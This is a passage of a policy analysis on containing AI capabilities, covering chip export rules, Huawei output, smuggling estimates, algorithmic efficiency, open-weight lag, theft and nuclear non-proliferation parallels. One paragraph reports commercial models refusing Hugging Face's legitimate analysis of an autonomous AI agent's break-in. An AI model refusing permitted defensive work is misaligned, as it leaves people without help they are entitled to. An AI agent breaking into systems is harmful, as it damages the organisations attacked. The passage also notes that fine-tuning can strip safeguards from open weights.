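On 16 November 2026, the US government announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It considers the risk that chips will be sent on to China higher than normal in these countries. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that officials will decide on licences case by case, taking into account how well each country enforces its own controls. American-owned companies are exempt if exporters report the shipments. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* dates the rule to 19 November, when it was published. The rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule.

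Sales records are a poor guide to where chips end up. Singapore, for example, accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most went straight from the factory to another country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government tracks the chips that enter Singapore and can help American officials check them.

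The rule also restricts renting, which had been legal. Demand from Chinese customers helped drive Southeast Asia's data centre boom, as CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports. The licence requirement applies once a data centre provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units:

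12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s

At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 760 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. This is far less than a frontier training run uses, but more than twice the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The chips that Nscale bought for its Norwegian site come to roughly seven times the licensing threshold, so a Chinese parent company could not keep using all of them without a licence. A company could still rent smaller quantities from several operators, but it would struggle to combine them into one large run.

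Another exception covers systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* says the Commerce Department considers less of a threat. Some of China's largest AI developers belong to companies in these businesses, such as ByteDance. If BIS grants the exception based on a company's business instead of how it uses the chips, much of the rented compute will be exempt from the rule.

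Nobody has a good count of rented compute, so the effect of the rule is hard to predict. ChinaTalk's estimate for China includes rented compute, but could be wrong by a factor of ten. Congress has not put the restriction into law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 22 November.

### Sales to the Gulf and data centres abroad

In the Gulf, the US government has moved in the opposite direction. In November 2025 it approved the export of tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to a letter by Representative Gregory Meeks quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. Meeks objected to both countries' close relations with China. According to McGuire, the 35,000 chips that the United States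 planned to sell to the Emirates alone had half the processing power of all the AI chips that Huawei produced in China in 2025.

In July 2026, the United Arab Emirates gained easier access to American AI chips and other advanced technology than any other state in the Middle East. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that the Commerce Department cited the country's support for the American war against Iran and its status as America's largest trading partner in the region. Earlier administrations had not granted this access because they feared the technology would leak to China.

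The Emirati exemption applies to named buyers and leaves the general licence requirement in place. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. G42, the Emirati company behind the Abu Dhabi campus, has approval for 270 days, until about April 2027. It must then either become a "U.S. company" or apply again. The US government can therefore reconsider that approval within a year, but chips already delivered would still be in Abu Dhabi.

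In both the Gulf and Southeast Asia, the rules favour data centres that American companies own. But on 20 November 2026, Trump said that he would not let American companies build data centres in other countries, or would put "a tremendous tax" on them if they did. The statement is not yet policy. He had not yet told his staff, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*, and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) adds that he gave no tax rate, timetable or legal basis. If he carries it out, fewer chips will leave the United States, but a larger share of the data centres built abroad will belong to companies that the American government has less power over.

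### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Memory is the scarcest part, so Epoch AI worked out how much Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that would supply.

| Huawei chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
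| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. The split between sources is much less certain, and the number for smuggled memory is based largely on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

Epoch AI then converted the chips into H100-equivalents using their rated arithmetic speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000, while the 5.9 million that Nvidia should sell come to 23 million:

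880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the rated speed of an Nvidia chip. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share would reach only 6%.

Rated speed probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform, because its software is less mature and its chips spend more time idle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. For running models, though, how fast a chip reads its memory often matters more than how fast it does arithmetic, and Huawei is less far behind in memory speed. In 2028, Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be about 1% of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed and 3.2% by memory speed.

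Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips. One of its new systems connects 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But data travelling between distant chips in Huawei's system shares parts of the network, which can become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well the system handles a large training run.

McGuire had reached a similar result in December 2025 with a simpler method, multiplying the performance that both companies announced for future chips by assumed production volumes. His aggressive scenario assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimates at the time, and two million in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025. McGuire's main scenario therefore assumed too few chips, but his conclusion still holds because he had also tested the higher figure.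 The two analyses aren't fully independent, since both rely on the companies' own plans and on estimates from SemiAnalysis.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Domestic production has been only part of China's chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. Its central estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

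Smugglers have to divert chips from legal trade and then sell them in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number smuggled at each of these two stages. For the first estimate, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raised the total to about 530,000 to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of cases are discovered.

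Epoch AI estimated the resale side by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, using reporters' accounts of the market, and adding an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This gave about 700,000, with an even wider range. Averaging the simulated results from both sides produced the figure of 660,000. It is close to the higher of the two estimates because a few very large values in both sets of results pull the average up.

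Two cases account for about nine tenths of the computing power in the export-side allegations. In one, American prosecutors have charged people associated with the server maker Supermicro. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres appeared to hold. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. If either allegation proves badly overstated, the low end of the range becomes more plausible.

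Other estimates are close to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI used some of the same assumptions about sellers.

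Even the low estimate of 290,000 is about 900 times the roughly 320 H100s a smuggler would need to move to supply a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Export controls can leave an outsider with far fewer chips than it wants, but they can't reliably stop every shipment of a few hundred. An agreement with a low threshold would therefore also need inspectors who can find the chips after delivery.

### Whether the controls slow China down or speed it up

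McGuire considers the production figures proof that the controls work. SMIC can't buy the machines it needs, and Huawei can't get enough HBM. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Epoch AI also attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls.

Nvidia argues that the restrictions harm the United States. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), it lobbied against limits on remote access because it expected them to backfire. The argument is that a Chinese company that can't get American chips has to buy Chinese ones, and its money and experience then help Chinese suppliers improve. Nvidia has a financial interest in this view, since it earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls.

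Epoch AI provides some of the best evidence for Nvidia's argument, though it supports the opposite conclusion. Nvidia's software is good largely because leading AI developers push its chips to their limits and report what fails. The controls send more of that work to Huawei. Chinese developers have strong reasons to help, and many publish their models, so they may be more willing than American ones to share technical details. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could become competitive this way, though it is still years behind. The controls also explain Huawei's interest in stacking dies, which it can develop with tools it can still import.

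Production is rising as well. Huawei's output is expected to nearly double, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, and the wafers that CXMT assigns to HBM should increase twentyfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. Nvidia's critics and supporters can both cite this growth, but it is unclear how much of it the controls caused, because Chinese firms would have had reason to expand anyway during a worldwide shortage of AI chips and memory. Much of Huawei's growth so far has also depended on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 used logic dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea, and only 240,000 of the chips expected in 2026 will contain Chinese HBM.

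Trump's case for selling the H200 depends on American chips replacing Chinese ones, which would happen only if Huawei had trouble finding buyers. But McGuire presents evidence that China's demand for AI compute already exceeds what Huawei can make. Huawei could therefore still sell everything it made, and imported chips would mostly add to China's total. The 879,000 chips that the US government approved in six months were equivalent to at least 880,000 H100s, as much as Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. If they had all arrived, they would have roughly doubled China's new supply for the year.

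The Chinese government has also shown that it may refuse American chips. McGuire thinks it restricted H20 imports to negotiate for better chips. If he is wrong and the government wanted to protect Huawei's market, selling more chips would have done little to slow China's move to self-sufficiency either. In both cases, Nvidia's argument overstates the American government's influence over what China decides to build.

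Up to about 2030, the figures support McGuire. The controls probably make China try harder, especially on software and packaging, but the extra effort has produced far less compute than the controls have withheld. The net effect after 2030 is harder to judge, because by then China may have its own lithography machines and stacked chips, partly as a result of the controls.

### How long chip control can last

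In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for China, the country assigns 18 times as many wafers to HBM in 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, about 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. So the controls can probably keep China behind a moving frontier until 2030, and perhaps for several years after. This assumes that the allies continue to withhold their machines and that the US government doesn't sell China the chips itself, as it came close to doing in 2026.

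If the aim is to keep China below a fixed amount of compute, the answer depends on the amount, and for many thresholds it is already too late. Take only the 240,000 Huawei chips that will contain Chinese HBM in 2026. Each has about half the speed of an H100, so together they equal 120,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would take:

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (120,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10⁷ seconds, or about four months

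Huawei's software would probably make this slower, and the chip is meant mainly for running models. Still, China could attempt such a run with one year's output of its least import-dependent HBM chips, and it also has millions of other H100-equivalents. A run ten times larger would take 2 million H100-equivalents for 90 days, and chips with Chinese HBM might be enough for that by about 2029 or 2030. An agreement that depends on China staying below either level will need China's consent.

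A state with no chip industry has to get all its chips from others. China's experience suggests that it would need more than ten years, and probably closer to twenty, to make competitive chips without foreign machines. If every supplier refused to sell, it would have only the chips already on its soil and could not replace them as they wore out. Even so, 20,000 H100-equivalents running for two years could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

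But such a state could turn to China. Huawei can't meet demand at home today, so it has little to export. If it reaches 12 million H100-equivalents a year in 2030, the 200,000 needed for a training run like Grok 4's would be less than 2% of its output. American and allied controls can therefore keep large numbers of new chips from most states until about 2030 without China's help. Keeping them away for ten years or more would require China to refuse to sell them too.

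## Whether models, methods and researchers can be kept from other states

Chips are hard to make and hard to hide in large numbers, which gives governments some control over who has them. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and people who know how to train one can take that knowledge to another state. Companies publish models that trail the best ones by about four to seven months. If they stopped, other states would have to train their own, but the number of chips needed for the same result would probably fall by a factor of three to six each year. A group of states that published nothing and guarded its models well could stay a few years ahead of an outside state with few chips, but it would be unlikely to keep a given level of capability to itself for ten years.

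### How fast the need for chips falls

Pilz and colleagues describe how better efficiency lets more developers reach a given capability and lets the leaders use the same gain to go further. How soon an outsider reaches that capability depends largely on how fast the need for chips falls.

Take a model as capable as Grok 4, which needed about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. With 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each H100, a 90-day run takes:

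(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 160,000 H100s

If better methods cut the number of chips needed for the same capability by a factor of three each year, it would take 1/27 as many after three years, or about 6,000. With a factor of six, it would take 1/216 as many, or about 750. The table also includes lower and higher rates, and its last column shows when 320 H100s would be enough, at which point the run would fit under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose.

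| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s after one year | H100s after three years | Years until 320 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 80,000 | 20,000 | 9 |
| 3-fold | 53,000 | 6,000 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 27,000 | 750 | 3.5 |
| 16-fold | 10,000 | 40 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | 2,700 | Fewer than one | 1.5 |

By December 2026, seventeen months after xAI released Grok 4, the requirement would be about 34,000 H100s at the threefold rate and 13,000 at the sixfold rate. Germany's Jupiter has 24,000 chips, which would be enough at the sixfold rate but not at the threefold rate. Jupiter would have needed 20 months to repeat the original run, but by then it may be able to match the result in three months.

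The cost in dollars falls faster, because chips improve too. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Abecassis and colleagues, in the notes to their blueprint, put the cost of training Grok 4 at $480 million. If both trends held for three years, the same capability would cost about $6 million at the threefold rate and less than $1 million at the sixfold rate. Export controls can deny an outsider the savings from newer chips, but not the savings from better methods, which work on chips it already has.

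While leaders keep building, they gain from more compute as well as better methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from methods, this means each year's leading run achieves what would have taken about fifteen times the previous run's compute using the previous year's methods. An outsider with a fixed number of chips gets only the threefold gain, but it would continue to get that gain each year if the leaders agreed to stop building, unless research stopped too.

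### What the estimates of the rate measure

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024), who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about threefold that Gundlach and others derived from the prices of open models. Both are close to the 2024 figure but confirm it only weakly, because one is a guess and the other is based on prices, while the 2024 study measured training compute.

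Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold by a different method. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI). They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models of the same generation share their methods and differ mainly in size, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays fixed while b rises, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of:

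e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. One Llama generation gives a fourfold rate and another a twentyfold rate, and the full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, which also published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the refinement of a model after pre-training, for instance by teaching it to reason through problems. It also follows only the models that needed the least compute for their capability at each date, which explains part of the difference from other estimates. Ho and colleagues' estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold when they looked only at the models with the best methods.

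MIRI asks how little training compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached, which is close to the question an outsider faces. But several things could inflate its estimate of a 60-fold rate. Developers may tune newer models to do well on the benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which a count of training compute misses. The 60-fold rate can't continue for long in any case, because after three years at that rate a single chip could train a model as good as Grok 4 in 90 days.

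An outsider with few chips may also gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute in large runs than in small ones. The paper suggests that measured progress may come more from the steady growth of training runs than from a stream of new ideas. If so, an agreement that stopped runs from growing would also slow efficiency gains, making confinement somewhat easier than the table implies.

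Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data. A government can reasonably plan on three- to sixfold progress a year, but it should also prepare for sixteenfold. At the sixteenfold rate, an outsider with 10,000 H100s is only a year behind.

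### How far published models trail

Most states don't need to train a model to get a good one, because anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. That gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

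The lag is somewhat longer for cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when it helps to keep model weights private, reports that the institute's tests from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. Commey notes that the institute has published no model-by-model results for the earlier period, so the narrowing is less certain than the current figure. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index.

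These figures compare public releases. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and never release some, so the best model in existence is further ahead than the best one on sale. Users still pay for closed models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, observes that closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks and that open ones are therefore always catching up.

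A four-month lag is short, considering how much less AI compute China has than the United States. Z.ai (which makes GLM), Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and DeepSeek are all Chinese. The lag for the rest of the world therefore depends largely on what a few Chinese companies decide to publish, and the Chinese government could tell them to stop publishing.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to want to stop the publication of open models yet. Commey points out that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and that China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of the same year calls for cross-border open-source communities. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to publication once open models approach the level of capability at which developers now guard their weights. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover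 publication more easily than most other routes by which AI spreads to other states, because publication is easy to observe and there are few leading developers.

### What publication makes irreversible

A developer can publish a closed model at any time but can't take it back afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) base their advice on this asymmetry in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai produced the framework together. Z.ai's acceptance of the point is more telling because its business relies on publishing models. Once the weights are out, the developer can't see who uses them or for what. It can release a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

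The developer also loses control of the safeguards, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Licences do little to prevent this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

Once a model is published, governments can still control the hardware needed to run it, though this matters more for some models than for others. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it published in July 2026. A small hospital is unlikely to have that many, but almost any government could get them. A state with 64 chips could use the model, but not on the scale of a large company, so chip controls still limit how much outside states can use a published model.

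This limit weakens over time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Stanford's AI Index that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Developers also release smaller models that run on ordinary computers.

Even a closed model is hard to eliminate once it exists. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, and classes both the creation and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Developers train a model on many chips at once and save copies along the way, so even an honest government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If governments reach an agreement before a dangerous model exists, they have to monitor only the large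 clusters that could train it, whereas afterwards they would have to monitor the chips that could run it, and each copy may need only a few.

### Distillation and theft

An outside developer can learn from a closed model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Much of the computation needed to find good answers has already been done by the stronger model, so the imitator can become more capable than its own compute would otherwise allow. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their estimate of efficiency.

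Distillation may help explain why the lag is so short. It fits Epoch AI's suggestion that most progress comes from data, because a strong model's answers are good training data. But nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the catching up it accounts for. An imitator can learn only what the other model's answers reveal, and it can't begin until it has access to that model. A developer can prevent this copying by keeping its best model to itself, but then it earns nothing from selling it. Companies that do sell access can refuse suspicious customers, though Commey notes that determined buyers go through intermediaries.

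Theft gives the thief the model itself, even if the developer has never released it. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer disk. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Pilz and colleagues count states, competitors and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal a model. A state that stole one would probably keep quiet about it, so the members of an agreement might not know that they had lost their lead.

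A stolen model loses value as developers build better ones, and a thief without the team that built it may find it hard to develop the next one. But if the members of an agreement have paused development, the stolen model stays as good as anything they have. They would therefore have to protect their existing models at least as carefully as competitors do in a race, even though those models no longer gave them a growing lead.

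An agreement could reduce all of these losses by limiting how many organisations hold the most capable models. Every additional company or government that trains one adds staff, data centres and suppliers through which a copy could leak. This favours a small membership, at least while the members keep training such models.

### How researchers carry methods across borders

Frontier developers used to explain their work in detail. OpenAI described the structure, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observe that improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies, when information leaks, or when two teams have the same idea. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on distributed training, which splits a training run among several sites. If these methods become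 good enough, an outsider could combine clusters that each look too small to matter.

People with the right experience are scarce, and money alone doesn't replace them. Abecassis and colleagues argue that Meta, despite having plenty of chips and data, has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. They also believe other countries could assemble enough of these researchers. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China.

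This count covers researchers with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025, and it includes people who either come from a third country or work in one. A Canadian who has spent twenty years at a company in California is among the 87, and so is someone born in China who works in Toronto. The count doesn't show how many of them would move, or how many have recently trained a very large model. Citations mostly reflect published work, often from years ago, but a new frontier project needs knowledge that is recent and largely secret. The count is better evidence of how much the two leading countries depend on people from elsewhere.

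Dependence on foreign researchers limits what a government can do. The United States can refuse to sell a chip to a foreign buyer, but it has little power to stop a foreign researcher from resigning and taking a job in their home country. It could encourage researchers to stay by offering better pay, easier immigration and more interesting work, which is how it attracted many of them. A government that barred foreigners from sensitive projects would lose some of its best staff to the countries it was worried about.

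China has shown that a state under export controls can still produce models close to the frontier. A shortage of chips has held it back more than any shortage of skilled people. Most other states are short of both. A partnership of the kind Abecassis and colleagues want would try to bring researchers home with good salaries and a shared purpose, but it would also have to give them enough chips to work with, so controls on chips help to keep researchers where they are.

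Under an agreement to stop, members would have to limit research itself. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would require some restrictions on research, ideally on work that makes AI more capable in general. Few people can now advance the state of the art, so a project that recruited many of them would be hard to hide. But the agreement would not bind a researcher who moved to a state outside it.

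Barnett argues that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do research, because a government could then get more research by running more copies of a model. A state without experienced researchers could partly compensate by stealing or downloading a model able to do their work. It would still need chips to run the copies and test the ideas they produce.

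The leaders would benefit first from automated AI research. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could run many more automated researchers than anyone else, and Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to widen as a result. Automated research would probably help the states with the most compute in a race, but during a pause it would make a shortage of talent less of a barrier to AI development and leave chips as the main one. A model that could do AI research would therefore be among the most dangerous to publish, even if it could do no direct harm.

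### Whether withholding models does more harm than good

Some critics oppose all efforts to keep AI capabilities from spreading. They argue that the most dangerous actors can steal or build what they want, so the restrictions mainly stop people who would have used the technology well.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes this case for poorer countries. Most of them can't train a large model, so open weights are one of the few ways they can have AI that a foreign company can't switch off. If richer states closed that route, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unmonitored models and suppliers outside Western regulation, which would leave governments less able to see what was going on. The evidence for this is uneven. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that controls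 create a black market. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools, but employees breaking workplace rules are weak evidence of what a government would do if it couldn't get a frontier model.

Commey argues more precisely that withholding a model delays everyone who has no other way to get something similar. A foreign intelligence service may need only a few months to find a substitute, while the people who maintain hospital software may need years, so the restriction could delay defenders longer than attackers.

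Restrictions on a model can hinder the people they are meant to protect. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the models refused, apparently because their safeguards classified the material as an attack. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, and a developer could also have given Hugging Face a private copy of a model without releasing it publicly.

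Supporters of withholding reply that it gives the leading developers time to build the defences that Pilz and colleagues want from them. On this view, a control can succeed even if the capability eventually spreads, provided it delays the spread long enough for those defences to be built.

How far is enough depends on how quickly defenders work. Commey's model gives the chance that a defender with early access finishes before an adversary finds a substitute and before the developer publishes. Suppose that defenders need about five months on average, as in Commey's main example, and that publication comes after a year. If an adversary needs four months on average, the rates are 2.5 and 3 a year, and the chance is:

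2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 3) × (1 − e^(−5.5)) ≈ 45%

If an agreement raised the adversary's average to two years, the chance would be 79%. If defenders took two years and the adversary three months, it would be only 11%, and a longer wait before publication would hardly help. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how long real attackers need, and the lag of open-weight models is only a rough stand-in. But the calculation shows why a delay of a year or two can be worthwhile even though the capability eventually spreads, provided defenders use the time.

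Commey's wider comparison of four policies is inconclusive. It ranks them by overall benefit to society under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came first in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and publishing with few restrictions in 7%. Commey warns against reading these shares as probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, permanent control came first in 32% of cases, almost as often as publishing with safeguards. Permanent control does best where many people would misuse the model and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find a substitute. An agreement that included the main publishers of open models would slow those adversaries' search for a substitute and so strengthen the case for control.

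One reply to Gomes's point about dependence is that states outside an agreement could use closed models without holding the weights, either over the internet or through data centres that inspectors can visit. Gomes accepts that this monitored access would keep more activity visible than a plain ban would. But those states would still depend on a foreign supplier, and would have good reason to ask for guarantees in return.

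The critics are right about most capabilities. Models that write software or translate documents will spread within months or a few years, and trying to stop them would take great effort and add little safety. The case for withholding a capability is strongest where having the better model doesn't protect anyone, as Pilz and colleagues fear in biotechnology. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse model.

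Limits on training compute don't cover all such systems. AlphaFold, the protein model from Google's DeepMind, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a ten-thousandth of the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. States that fear biological weapons would have to control specialised models and their data separately, and also restrict later steps, such as ordering dangerous genetic material.

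## What nuclear non-proliferation shows about keeping a technology to a few states

More than eighty years after the first nuclear explosion, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Most of the others never tried to build them, so international controls can have directly stopped about twenty states at most. The controls worked best when the United States and the Soviet Union both supported them, and when the country seeking weapons depended on one of the two for protection and nuclear supplies. An agreement on AI could restrict chips roughly as nuclear controls restrict uranium and plutonium. But a trained model is easy to copy and gets cheaper to reproduce every year, so the same methods would probably delay the spread of AI for much less time.

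### Kennedy's warning and the nine nuclear states

In March 1963, four states had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Asked at a news conference whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests, President Kennedy said that without an agreement there might be ten nuclear states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

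Only five more states have nuclear weapons today: China, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. According to The Indian Express' *India deploys active nuclear warheads*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

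The gap between Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear states and today's nine overstates what the controls achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty that would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and he described his figures as a feeling that haunted him. A better starting point is the thirty or so states that have explored building a bomb. Ten of them succeeded, counting South Africa. The controls stopped at most the other twenty or so, although they may also have persuaded some states not to start.

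### How the controls fitted together

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little in the 1960s, but neither wanted more nuclear states. The Soviet government particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, as the historian Leopoldo Nuti stresses in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), which collects reviews of research on the subject.

The two superpowers led negotiations on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear states promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and, as H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015) describes it, to move credibly towards disarmament. According to Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), the superpowers never kept the promise to disarm, which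 has caused trouble at every review conference since.

*UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the May 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. The treaty remains in force, and almost every state has signed it, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

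The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects members' nuclear sites to check that civilian material is not diverted. It can refer a state that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council. At first, inspectors had to agree the time, frequency and scope of their visits with each government, which made inspections easy to evade. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government set up a secret weapons programme with 7,000 staff, which Western inspectors failed to find for nearly a decade. IAEA members agreed on stronger inspection powers in 1997.

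India stayed outside the treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. Its seven original members, including the Soviet Union, agreed on a list of materials and equipment whose export they would regulate.

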